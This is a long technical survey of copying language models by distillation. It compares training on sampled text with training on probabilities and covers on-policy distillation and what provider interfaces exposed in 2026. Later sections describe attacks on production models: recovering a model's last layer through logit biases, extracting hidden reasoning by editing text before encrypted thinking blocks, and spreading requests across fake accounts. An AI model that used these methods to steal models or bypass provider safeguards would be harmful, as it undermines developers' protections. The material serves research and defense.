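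For longer blocks, Ivanov and colleagues add an upper bound on the log-probability, based on the inequality ln a ≤ ln b + (a − b)/b for any positive a and b, where a is the unknown probability and b is a guess at it. Because the right-hand side contains a rather than ln a, averaging over random orders estimates the bound without bias. For blocks of 16 tokens filled in one at a time, the two bounds place the perplexity between 18.47 and 19.30. If the sampler fills each block in only two steps, the range widens to 22.50–38.43. Ivanov and colleagues expect the method to be hard to apply to models that generate hundreds of tokens without blocks.

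Turok and colleagues instead avoid the sum over orders by using a fixed rule to decide which positions to fill next, so only one order can produce a given text. To evaluate the text, they replay the sampler, insert the true token wherever it would have drawn one, and add up the log-probabilities of those tokens. This takes as many passes through the network as generating the text. For LLaDA, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, the exact perplexity on Wikipedia text is 14.50, compared with a bound of 15.29.

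These exact values apply only to the sampler with that rule. The same network defines a different distribution for each way of choosing positions, so its exact values in the table differ (18.46 and 19.73). The method does not cover samplers that choose positions at random or revise earlier tokens, and Kuleshov and colleagues list some form of revision for all three open models they compare. Exact probabilities are therefore available for some diffusion language models, but not necessarily with the sampler that produces the best text.

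### Choosing the student's family

A student model can belong to a different family from its teacher, because any teacher can supply training samples. The student's family determines whether it can compute the probability of a given token sequence. An autoregressive student can compute the exact probability, a masked diffusion student can do so only under a fixed unmasking rule, and a GAN cannot compute probabilities at all.

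A copier who wants the probabilities of a reasoning model's answers could train an autoregressive student on questions and answers without the reasoning. The student would estimate p(y|x) in one pass, having learned the average over reasoning texts from examples. But Lin and colleagues' results on hidden text imply that some distributions that are easy to sample with reasoning are infeasible for such a student to represent. If the teacher needs long calculations to find its answers, the student may be a poor copy.

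An explicit student can also be too inaccurate to stand in for an implicit teacher. Ivanov and colleagues used an autoregressive model as the guess b in their upper bound for the diffusion model. The bound was much looser than with guesses from the diffusion model's own orders, and training the autoregressive model further on text from the diffusion model barely tightened it. The bound depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each text, so it magnifies errors that would have little effect on the average log-loss.

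Some students can generate text either one token at a time or by diffusion. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by further training an autoregressive model, and it can still generate one token at a time with only slightly lower quality. In that mode, its token probabilities give the exact probability of any sequence, but this is not the probability that the faster diffusion mode would produce the same sequence.

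## Training a copy on next-token probabilities or on sampled text

An autoregressive student can learn from the teacher's next-token probabilities or from text sampled from the teacher. Both lead to the same student given unlimited data and computing time, but the probabilities can be far more useful than samples when data is limited. Even so, several strong students have learned from text alone.

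### The two losses

Let p be the teacher's next-token distribution in some context and q the student's. A copier who sees all of p can train the student to minimise the cross-entropy

L_prob = −Σ p(a) · ln q(a),

with the sum running over every token a in the vocabulary. A copier who sees only one token a that the teacher sampled can minimise the log-loss on that token:

L_text = −ln q(a).

The teacher samples each token a with probability p(a), so the average value of L_text is exactly L_prob. The cross-entropy is the KL divergence KL(p‖q) plus the entropy of p, which the student can't change, so both losses are smallest when q = p. If the student is too small to match p, the best it can do is still the same under both losses, because they agree on average for every q. (These logarithms are natural, as in most papers on training, so the losses are in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

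The same holds for whole texts. If the teacher writes the text, the student's average log-loss on it equals the sum of the cross-entropies at each position. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* says that training on sampled sequences "arrives at the same objective" as training on the full distributions.

Training on sampled text gives noisier updates than training on the teacher's probabilities, and the two match only when the updates from many samples are averaged. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities p of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the student's probabilities q are each 1/3. Training on the probabilities changes the student's three logits in proportion to p − q, which is +0.33, −0.09 and −0.24. Training on a sampled token replaces p with 1 for that token and 0 for the others. If the teacher samples the first token, the changes are +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. If it samples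 the third, which happens 9% of the time, they are −0.33, −0.33 and +0.67, which moves the first and third logits in the wrong direction.

To see how many samples this takes, suppose the teacher chooses among 50 roughly equally likely tokens in one context, and the student's probabilities are simply the frequencies in 1,000 samples. The expected KL divergence is about

(50 − 1) / (2 × 1,000) = 0.0245 nats,

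or 0.035 bits. Reducing it to 0.001 nats would take about 24,500 samples. The hidden-coin copy's average error of 0.72/m bits follows from the same formula with two outcomes instead of 50. A copier who sees the probabilities needs only one query, and the error is zero.

The same context rarely appears twice, so a student trained on text usually gets one sample per context. It can still learn because a neural network uses the same parameters in every context, and much of the sampling noise averages out over similar contexts.

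In 2015, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained students on a teacher's full output distribution. One explanation for why this helps is that the relative probabilities of the wrong answers also carry information, which they called dark knowledge. In 2016, Kim and Rush introduced, for machine translation, training on whole sequences the teacher had generated. *SODA* (2026) describes this as still the standard method when a teacher provides only text.

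### How fast a student can learn from each signal

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, calculated how many examples a student needs to copy a teacher. Their setup has S possible contexts and A possible tokens. Each of the n examples consists of a random context and a token the teacher sampled in that context. The student may also see the teacher's probability for that token, or for every token. They measure the student's error by total variation distance, averaged over contexts, for the teacher that is hardest to copy.

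| The copier sees | The error shrinks like | Examples for an error of 0.01, with S = 100 and A = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled token | √(SA/n) | 50 million |
| The sampled token and its probability | SA/n | 500,000 |
| The whole distribution | S/n | 10,000 |

The last column ignores constant and logarithmic factors, so only the ratios between its rows mean much.

A student trained on the teacher's whole next-token distribution can match the teacher exactly in every context in the training data, so its only errors are in other contexts. A student given only the probability of each sampled token also makes errors on tokens that were never sampled in a given context. A student trained on the tokens alone has to estimate every probability from frequencies, and halving the error in those estimates takes four times as many examples.

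The middle case has a trap. It seems natural to adapt the cross-entropy by multiplying each sampled token's log-loss by the probability the teacher gave it:

−Σ p(aᵢ) · ln q(aᵢ), summed over the samples.

However, a token with probability p(a) already appears in a fraction p(a) of the samples. Weighting those samples by p(a) counts the probability twice, so the student converges to a distribution proportional to p² instead of p. This is the same distortion as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, and more data does not remove it. Zhao and Zhu prove that the naive loss recovers p only if, in every context, the teacher's tokens are all equally likely or one of them has probability 1.

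To fix this, Zhao and Zhu minimise the squared difference between ln q(a) and ln p(a) for each sampled token. This loss is zero when the student assigns the right probability to every token it has seen, however often each token appeared. In simulations with 100 contexts and 25 tokens, the error of the naive loss levelled off while the errors of the other three methods kept falling. Zhao and Zhu also built a difficult teacher for each signal, and the errors shrank at the predicted rates.

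These are worst-case rates, and the gap can be smaller. If the teacher nearly always chooses the same token in each context, the error of a student trained only on sampled tokens can also shrink in proportion to 1/n. The analysis also treats contexts as unrelated, so a student learns nothing about one context from another. For a language model, S would be so large that the bounds would be useless. Zhao and Zhu leave students that generalise between contexts to future work.

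Their results are about the number of examples needed, but access to the probabilities can also affect computing time. In the noisy parity distributions, 10% of the last bits are flipped. A copier who sees the probabilities of the last bit can always identify the correct parity, because the correct bit has probability 0.9 even when the sampled bit is wrong, so Gaussian elimination works again. With the random strings alone, finding the secret subset is infeasible under the noisy parity assumption. The two losses have the same minimum here too, but finding it is feasible only with the probabilities, and ordinary neural-network training might still miss it.

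### Experiments with full and truncated distributions

Most large experiments compare a student trained on a teacher's probabilities with one trained on ordinary corpus text, rather than on text sampled from the teacher. They also usually measure how well the student predicts the corpus, not how closely it matches the teacher. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about copying.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Students that learned from a teacher's probabilities predicted the corpus better than students of the same size that learned from the corpus alone when the number of training tokens was modest. With enough tokens or computing power, the students without a teacher always caught up. When the computing power used to train the teacher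 was also counted, and the teacher had no other use, distillation was never better than training on the corpus alone.

They also found that improving the teacher beyond some point raised the student's loss on the corpus. The KL divergence between teacher and student increased with the teacher's ability in every case, so a student of a given size copies a stronger teacher less faithfully, even when it is trained on all the teacher's probabilities.

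*Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing the full distributions for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3. Researchers therefore often store only the probabilities of the k most probable tokens at each position, as *Let the Data Decide* (2026) does.

This truncation biases the student. If the copier rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, as top-k sampling does, the student learns to give those tokens too much probability and all other tokens none. Anshumann and colleagues prove that the student learns the same bias if the copier leaves the probabilities unscaled and uses the KL divergence as the loss. A student that matched the truncated target perfectly would have an infinite KL divergence from the teacher.

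An alternative is to draw several tokens at random from the teacher's distribution at each position and use their frequencies as the target. These frequencies are noisy but correct on average, and rare tokens sometimes appear. Anshumann and colleagues compared the two methods by training 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of web text, with a teacher ten times as large.

| Training target at each position | Loss on web text (nats per token) |
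|---|---|
| The actual next token in the corpus | 2.81 |
| The teacher's 12 most probable tokens | 2.87 |
| The teacher's 50 most probable tokens | 2.80 |
| The teacher's 300 most probable tokens | 2.76 |
| Random draws from the teacher, with 2.4 different tokens on average | 2.77 |
| Random draws from the teacher, with about 12 different tokens | 2.75 |
| The teacher's full distribution | 2.75 |

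The student did worse with only the teacher's top 12 tokens than with no teacher, but with about 12 randomly drawn tokens it did as well as with the full distribution. The direction in which the random draws would change the network's parameters differed from that of the full distribution by 4 degrees, compared with 58 degrees for the top 12 tokens and 30 degrees for the top 300.

The truncated students were also overconfident. In a calibrated model, for example, tokens given a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. The average calibration error was 4.7 percentage points for students trained on the top 12 tokens, 0.8 for those trained on about 12 random tokens and 0.7 for those trained on the full distribution.

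This experiment comes close to comparing the two losses directly, because the random draws are samples from the teacher. The results suggest that a few samples per position can replace the full distribution. Someone copying a model through a text-only interface could collect the same kind of target by submitting each prefix several times, but would need several requests for every position in the training text. The experiment did not test one sample per position, which is what ordinary sampled text provides.

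Truncation damaged the students' probabilities more than their abilities. In a larger experiment, students with 3 billion parameters learned from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 100 billion tokens. The student trained on the top 12 tokens had a much higher loss than the one trained on the corpus alone (2.50 compared with 2.37), but a better average score on a set of language-understanding tests (56.6 compared with 55.6). The student trained on the full distribution had a loss of 2.34 and an average score of 57.5. Someone who judged these copies only by their test scores could overlook the damage to the probabilities.

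One way to repair truncated targets is to add an artificial token that stands for all tokens outside the top k, so that the student at least learns their total probability. With 50 tokens, this reduced the loss in the smaller experiment from 2.80 to 2.77. Spreading the missing probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary raised the loss to 2.85, because real tokens differ greatly in frequency.

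Busbridge and colleagues found that keeping only the top 128 tokens out of about 32,000 increased the loss by 0.11 nats, and keeping the smallest set with 90% of the probability increased it by 0.13. Giving the truncated target 70% of the weight and the actual next token 30% brought the loss back to within 0.01 nats of full distillation. However, training on the actual next token moves the student towards the corpus, which helps a copier only where the corpus resembles what the teacher would write.

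### On-policy distillation

A student trained on the teacher's text learns only from contexts that the teacher produced. When the student later generates text, it continues from its own output. If that output contains an error that the teacher never makes, the context is unlike anything in the training data, and further errors become more likely. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls this a train-test mismatch. The full-distribution loss has the same problem if the contexts come from the teacher or a corpus.

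In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The copier runs the teacher on the student's answer and records the probability it gives to each token, given the text before it.
3. For each token, the copier subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from that of the teacher's.
4. Training makes the token more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.

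Suppose the student gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If the student writes the first token, the difference in log-probability is ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59, so training raises that token's probability. If it writes the second, the difference is ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, so training lowers it. This version uses only the token the student wrote. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as the most common version because it needs the least computation.

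The teacher has to evaluate text that it might never write itself. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small model answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were an arithmetic problem. The large teacher gives low probabilities to the tokens where the small model starts to go wrong, but a high probability to the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from the mistaken reasoning before it.

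For this reason, the usual method needs an interface that offers scoring, so that a single pass through the teacher scores the whole answer. If the interface only continues text, the copier could estimate the teacher's probability for each token by counting samples, but at 100 samples per position, a 1,000-token answer would take 100,000 requests. The copier can instead request one next token after each prefix of the student's answer and train on those tokens with the ordinary log-loss. This takes 1,000 requests for the same answer and still teaches the student how the teacher would continue from the student's mistakes.

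#### Matching what the student writes

The average of the differences, with the sign reversed, is the reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p). It is large if the student often produces something that the teacher rarely does, whereas the ordinary divergence is large if the student rarely produces something that the teacher often does.

In the first section's three-bit example, the copy that omits 110 has an infinite KL divergence. Its reverse KL divergence is only log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, because the target also produces every string the copy produces. On-policy training can therefore produce a student that writes plausible text but is a poor evaluator of texts it has learned to avoid.

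In experiments on corpus text, the direction of the divergence made a large difference to the quality of the probabilities. With a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher and a 546-million-parameter student, Busbridge and colleagues measured a corpus loss of 2.42 nats for the ordinary divergence and 2.70 for the reverse. Anshumann and colleagues measured 2.75 and 3.37 in their setting.

Minimizing the reverse divergence also can't make the student learn a token that it never samples. Thinking Machines therefore starts with ordinary training on the teacher's text, which can make new tokens likely, and then uses on-policy distillation.

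Another choice is whether to account for a token's effect on the rest of the answer. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* explains that the sequence-level version treats the sum of the differences over the rest of the answer as a reward, so training can discourage a token that leads to larger differences later. The token-level version compares the two distributions separately at each position. Thinking Machines considers only the immediate token and reports that including later ones did not improve performance.

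Some systems compare several tokens at each position instead of one, usually the student's most probable tokens rather than the teacher's. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) uses the student's top 16, for continuations of up to 512 tokens. *SWE-OPD* (2026) applies the same idea to programming tasks whose histories can exceed 128,000 tokens, where storing the teacher's full distributions would be impractical. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that the ordinary divergence uses the teacher's top tokens and the reverse divergence uses the student's. An interface that returns only the teacher's top tokens may therefore lack the probabilities that on-policy training needs.

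#### Measured gains

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the student writes answers and receives a reward for correct ones. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter student, already trained on teachers' outputs, which scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the student scored 55.6% at the start, 61.3% after reinforcement learning and 63.3% after on-policy distillation.

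A reward for a correct answer gives one piece of feedback on the whole text, while the teacher's probabilities give feedback on every token. This may explain much of the difference in compute, but the experiment does not show how on-policy distillation compares with more training on the teacher's text.

Thinking Machines made that comparison. After training on 400,000 prompts with answers from a teacher, a student of the same size scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts raised this to 70%. Extrapolating from earlier in the training, the company estimated that ordinary training on text would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. That would take 9 to 30 times as much computation as on-policy distillation, depending on whether one counts the computation used to produce the teacher's text.

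The estimate relies on extrapolation, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The gain can't be credited to the teacher's probabilities alone, because on-policy distillation also trains the student on its own mistakes, and the first stage used text from a different teacher.

A student model can train on its own answers without access to the teacher's probabilities. *SODA* describes generative adversarial distillation, in which a discriminator learns to rate the teacher's answers above the student's, and the student learns to write answers that the discriminator rates higher. An ideal classifier trained to tell the two sets of answers apart would also give the ratio of an answer's probability under the teacher to its probability under the student. The logarithm of that ratio is the sequence-level reward in on-policy distillation. A real discriminator only approximates the ratio, and it rates the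 whole answer rather than each token. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies another kind of feedback, in which the student's answers are judged by criteria derived from the teacher's written answers.

### Different tokenizers

Next-token probabilities are easy to compare only if the teacher and student divide text into the same tokens. *SimCT* (2026) identifies two obstacles when they don't: their vocabularies contain different tokens, and they split the same text into different sequences.

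Suppose the teacher's vocabulary contains both "sun" and "sunlight", with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 in some context, and no other token begins with "sun". The student has no token for "sunlight", so it writes "sun" followed by "light". The student should give "sun" a probability of 0.3, because that is how often the teacher's text continues with those letters, but it would learn 0.1 if it were trained to match the teacher's probability for the token "sun".

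The teacher's probability for the next token is also the wrong target. After "sun", the student should give "light" a probability of at least 0.2/0.3, or 2/3. But given the token "sun", the teacher may give "light" a very low probability, because its own tokenizer encodes "sunlight" as one token.

*Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) shows how to convert the teacher's probabilities exactly with a recursive calculation, and gives a faster approximation. Other methods lose some information. *SimpleOPD* (2026) applies the teacher's scores only where both tokenizers produce the same piece of text. According to *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026), one earlier method sorts both distributions from most to least probable and compares them rank by rank, ignoring the token each probability belongs to. If the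 teacher gave "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the student gave "no" 0.9 and "yes" 0.1, this comparison would show no difference.

Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) point out in *X-Token* that some earlier losses also suppress important tokens missing from the shared vocabulary. Their method uses a table of correspondences between the two vocabularies, and it had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared in all four teacher-student pairings.

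Training on sampled text avoids the problem because the copier can run the student's tokenizer on the teacher's text, whatever vocabulary the teacher used.

### Strong students trained on text alone

In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a series of small models that it had trained on text from its reasoning model R1. According to Thinking Machines, the two based on Alibaba's 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024 after training on 800,000 examples. A later 8-billion-parameter model that learned from a newer version of R1 scored 86%.

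That last score shows that a student can become very good at competition mathematics without seeing its teacher's probabilities. It is higher than the 74.4% that Alibaba reached with on-policy distillation for a student of the same size, but the teachers and training data were different, so the comparison does not show that text is the better signal.

Part of the reason may be that a reasoning model's text contains so much information, since each example includes the working as well as the final answer. Doron-Arad and colleagues showed how much this can matter in simple autoregressive models. Their learner succeeded efficiently when it saw the whole sequence but not when it saw only the last bit.

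Training on sampled text also has disadvantages. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training models to use websites, notes that a teacher's text mixes its decisions, such as which button to click, with its writing style. A small student has to learn both, even if only the decisions are useful. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which students imitated a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

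Training on probabilities has little advantage over training on sampled text when the teacher gives one token nearly all the probability, as it often does in the middle of a calculation or a line of code. After 1,000 samples, the observed frequency of a token with probability 0.99 typically has an error of about 0.003, compared with 0.016 for a token with probability 0.5. If every next token has probability 0 or 1, a sample provides the same information as the probabilities.

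The advantage also shrinks with more training data. When Anshumann and colleagues trained their 300-million-parameter students on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, the student trained only on the corpus had the same loss (2.48) as the one trained on the teacher's full distribution. The student trained on the full distribution still had a slightly higher average test score (46.2 compared with 45.0). Sampling noise should fade in the same way when the teacher generates the text, though it didn't generate this corpus.

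Probabilities are still useful when queries are limited, when many continuations are plausible, or when the copier cares about rare continuations, which take many samples to measure. A student that misses a rare token can still write well, but its estimate of the probability of a text containing that token can be badly wrong.

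## What language-model interfaces reveal and what copiers have used

A copier can use only what the teacher's interface returns. In late 2026, several of the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic returned text without probabilities. Withholding probabilities makes copying less efficient but doesn't prevent it. The large copying campaigns that Anthropic describes targeted the model's written reasoning, which is text.

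### Five kinds of interface

Interfaces that return probabilities usually give them as natural logarithms, called log-probabilities or logprobs. In an earlier example, the teacher had three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose it samples the first.

| The interface returns | In the example | What the copier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The first token | One sample |
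| The sampled token's log-probability | The first token, −0.41 | The probability of a token the teacher chose |
| The top few log-probabilities | −0.41 and −1.41, for the top two | The probabilities of the likeliest tokens |
| All the logits | 2, 1 and 0 | The whole next-token distribution |
| Scores for supplied text | −2.41, if the copier supplies the third token | The probability of any text the copier chooses |

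A copier that receives only text observes samples, which puts it in the top row of the first section's grid. With any of the other four interfaces, it observes probabilities and belongs in the bottom row. The column depends on the student, and an autoregressive student belongs in both columns.

Some of the hardness results no longer apply when a copier has even the weakest of the four probability signals, the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens. These are enough to identify the flipped bits in noisy parity and to tell heads from tails in hidden coins.

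If the copier can supply prefixes, scoring and full logits give the same information but differ in how many requests they need. Scoring gives the probability of a whole text in one request, but finding a next-token distribution takes about one request per vocabulary token. Full logits give that distribution in one request, but finding the probability of a text takes one request for each of its tokens.

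### What the providers offered in late 2026

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* described one of the company's main interfaces as of 4 October 2026. A developer could request the log-probability of each token the model wrote, along with up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The developer could also set the temperature and top-p, and add a bias to the logits of specific tokens. The page listed no setting for scoring supplied text or for making the model continue an unfinished reply. According to the page, support varied between models.

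Reasoning models offered less access. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, supports neither log-probabilities nor custom values for temperature and top-p. As of 25 November, OpenAI told developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove these settings from requests to GPT-6 models unless they had turned reasoning off. This is possible with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which implies that the first three can still return log-probabilities when they answer without reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and its announcement didn't mention log-probabilities.

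Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* (undated) describes an Anthropic interface for programs written for OpenAI's interface. It ignores requests for log-probabilities and logit biases. On Claude 4.7 and later models, it also rejects temperatures below 1 and treats higher values as 1, so 1 is the only temperature available. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (undated), Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) indicate that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted custom values on 3 November.

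Anthropic has also stopped letting users of some models write the beginning of a reply. As of 3 September, Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* warned that both models would return an error if a request included such a beginning. Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, can reject supplied beginnings and custom sampling settings. The release notes for Claude Fable 5.2, dated 9 November, mention neither restriction.

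Google introduced log-probabilities and later appears to have withdrawn them from its newer models. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced them for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Google's Vertex AI platform, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. By August 2026, J_Kvt was asking on Google's developer forum why the newer models no longer returned them, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. A reply said this was intended and applied to all "3.X models".

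Other users had similar experiences, though a forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation. In an undated thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one developer quoted an error message that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not support log-probabilities. The developer's code set the temperature to 0 and had worked until that day, so Google allowed some control over sampling. Another user found that log-probabilities had also stopped working on Gemini 2.5, although J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a developer noted that Google's newer interface had no fields for them. These reports don't cover models after the Gemini 3 series or show whether users can supply the beginning of a reply.

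None of this applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model and read every logit, score any text, supply any prefix and see all the reasoning. They already have an exact copy, so they need a student only if they want something different, such as a smaller model. Much of the research on distillation, including the experiments with Llama 3 in the last section, uses open-weight teachers because they allow this full access.

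### How log-probabilities exposed part of a model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that log-probabilities could reveal some of a model's parameters as well as its predictions. They recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models through the public interface.

A Transformer summarises the text so far as a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

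logits = W · (hidden state).

The vocabulary is usually much larger than h, so the logits can't vary freely. Suppose h is 2 and the vocabulary has three tokens, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third logit is the sum of the first two for every prompt. Someone who collected the logits for many prompts would notice that they all lie on a plane and conclude that h is 2.

The same reasoning works for large models. For Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters and a hidden size of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 sets of logits were enough to find the hidden size. After that, each new set was a combination of earlier ones, apart from rounding errors. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models and found the hidden size to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of the official 768, and concluded that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

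The same data reveal W up to an unknown h-by-h matrix. Outsiders cannot remove this ambiguity, because stretching or rotating the hidden states and adjusting the last layer to compensate leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

OpenAI's interface returned only the top few log-probabilities, but it accepted logit biases. A large enough bias moved any token into the top few, and the user could subtract the bias to find the token's original value. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and confirmed that their hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $200, and they estimated that recovering its full last layer would cost less than $2,000.

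The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's original LLaMA, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a hidden size of 8,192, it has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. A copier can't use it to generate or evaluate text without the rest of the network, but knowing it could let the copier work out the full next-token distribution from a small fraction of the logits. With a hidden size of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 100,000, about 2% of the logits would normally determine the rest.

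Carlini and colleagues notified the affected providers before publishing. OpenAI approved the extraction of its models' parameters in advance and helped confirm the results, and the researchers then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One of OpenAI's changes was to return the log-probabilities from before any bias was applied.

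If an interface removes log-probabilities but keeps logit biases, users can still recover information about the logits, a case Carlini and colleagues also analysed. In the three-token example, greedy decoding switches from the first token to the second once the second token's bias exceeds 1. By varying the bias, a user who sees only text can therefore learn that the two logits differ by 1.

### Copying a model's reasoning

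Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* alleges that unauthorised copiers have used thousands of fake accounts to run distillation campaigns against its models on an "industrial scale". It says they target the capabilities of advanced models, especially the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. It also argues that a student trained this way may acquire dangerous capabilities without the teacher's safeguards against misuse, such as those concerning cyberattacks and weapons. Anthropic names no one in this statement and gives no evidence or more precise figures, so outsiders can't use it to check the scale. There is also no reply from an accused party to weigh against it.

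The interface hides Claude's reasoning from users by returning it as an encrypted "thinking block". The user's program sends the block back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic, users could edit the part of the conversation before a block and get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it.

Anthropic's interface now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If they don't match, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed. For Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every account.

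On several of these models, a thinking block also works only in the account that created it or a linked one. This makes it harder for a copier to move collected conversations to a new account after a ban. Other measures include classifiers meant to detect distillation. Anthropic lists "reasoning_extraction" among its categories of refused requests, and judged in September that this category produced few false positives.

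With GPT-6.2, OpenAI also changed how it treats earlier reasoning when a developer edits the beginning of a conversation. OpenAI does not give a reason in its announcement.

In the grid's terms, these campaigns collect samples. A copier who obtains the reasoning gets the intermediate steps as well as the result, and in the simple autoregressive models that Doron-Arad and colleagues studied, having those steps made an infeasible learning problem easy. Encrypting the reasoning therefore withholds a signal that copiers could still collect if the interface only stopped returning log-probabilities.

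### What withholding probabilities achieves

Removing both log-probabilities and logit biases makes it practically impossible to recover the last layer with the 2024 method. In principle, a copier could estimate the probabilities by sampling instead. Suppose the hidden size is 2,048, and the copier needs the log-probabilities of 2,049 tokens in each of 2,049 contexts, with a standard error of 0.001. Even if those tokens were all equally likely, each context would take about 2 billion samples, for a total of more than 4 trillion.

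A provider that withholds scores also prevents on-policy distillation in its usual form, in which the teacher scores text the student has written. The copier can instead ask the teacher to continue that text from each position, but this takes many more requests, and the provider can block it by refusing to continue supplied prefixes.

Fixing the temperature at 1 prevents greedy decoding, which makes logit biases less revealing. But it also prevents users from distorting the distribution, so each sample comes from the model's own distribution if the provider does not alter the probabilities. Some providers mark their text. Anthropic's release notes of 3 November list a watermark on text from Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but don't describe how it works, so it is unclear whether a student model trained on the text would reproduce it.

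None of these restrictions prevents a copier from training a good student on ordinary answers. DeepSeek's small reasoning models became strong at mathematics by training on text alone, although that text included the teacher's reasoning. Probabilities mainly reduce the number of examples a student needs, and a copier can partly make up for not having them by collecting more text. The evidence for this comes from research on distillation in general, so it shows only indirectly how much the restrictions slow actual copiers.

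Withholding probabilities more clearly harms users who aren't copying anything. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer describes turning reasoning off to get log-probabilities, which they use to judge how confident a model is when it sorts items into categories. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another developer who lost access to log-probabilities asks for a different way to score confidence. Users can instead estimate a label's probability by repeating the question, but this takes many more requests. If a model gives a label with probability 0.9, estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 900 requests, whereas an interface that returns log-probabilities can provide it in one.

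Losing access to log-probabilities matters less for reasoning models, because an answer's log-probability reflects the model's confidence only after the reasoning it has just written. A model that answers "12" in 30% of runs may give that answer a probability of 0.99 once its reasoning has reached it. Users need repeated runs to find the overall figure, even with log-probabilities.

Because of the restrictions on reasoning, developers may now have to rewrite programs that edit earlier parts of a conversation for legitimate reasons, such as to shorten it. Anthropic warns that removing thinking blocks to avoid errors can make a model write significantly more tokens, which makes each request more expensive.

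A provider could compromise by returning only the log-probability of each token the model writes. That would be enough for the developer who sorts items into categories and requested just one log-probability per position. But it would also help copiers. In Zhao and Zhu's worst-case example, adding the sampled token's probability cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of 100. A provider could limit how many log-probabilities each account receives, since checking a label takes only a few and training a student takes millions. But someone with thousands of fake accounts could spread the requests among them.

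## Testing whether a copy matches the original

A copier who has trained a student needs to test how closely it matches the teacher. Customers run similar tests to check whether a provider is serving the model they pay for, and a model's owner may want to check whether a rival's model is a copy. Testers can find many differences from text alone, but tests that also use probabilities can need far fewer requests.

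### Separating the student's error from the teacher's randomness

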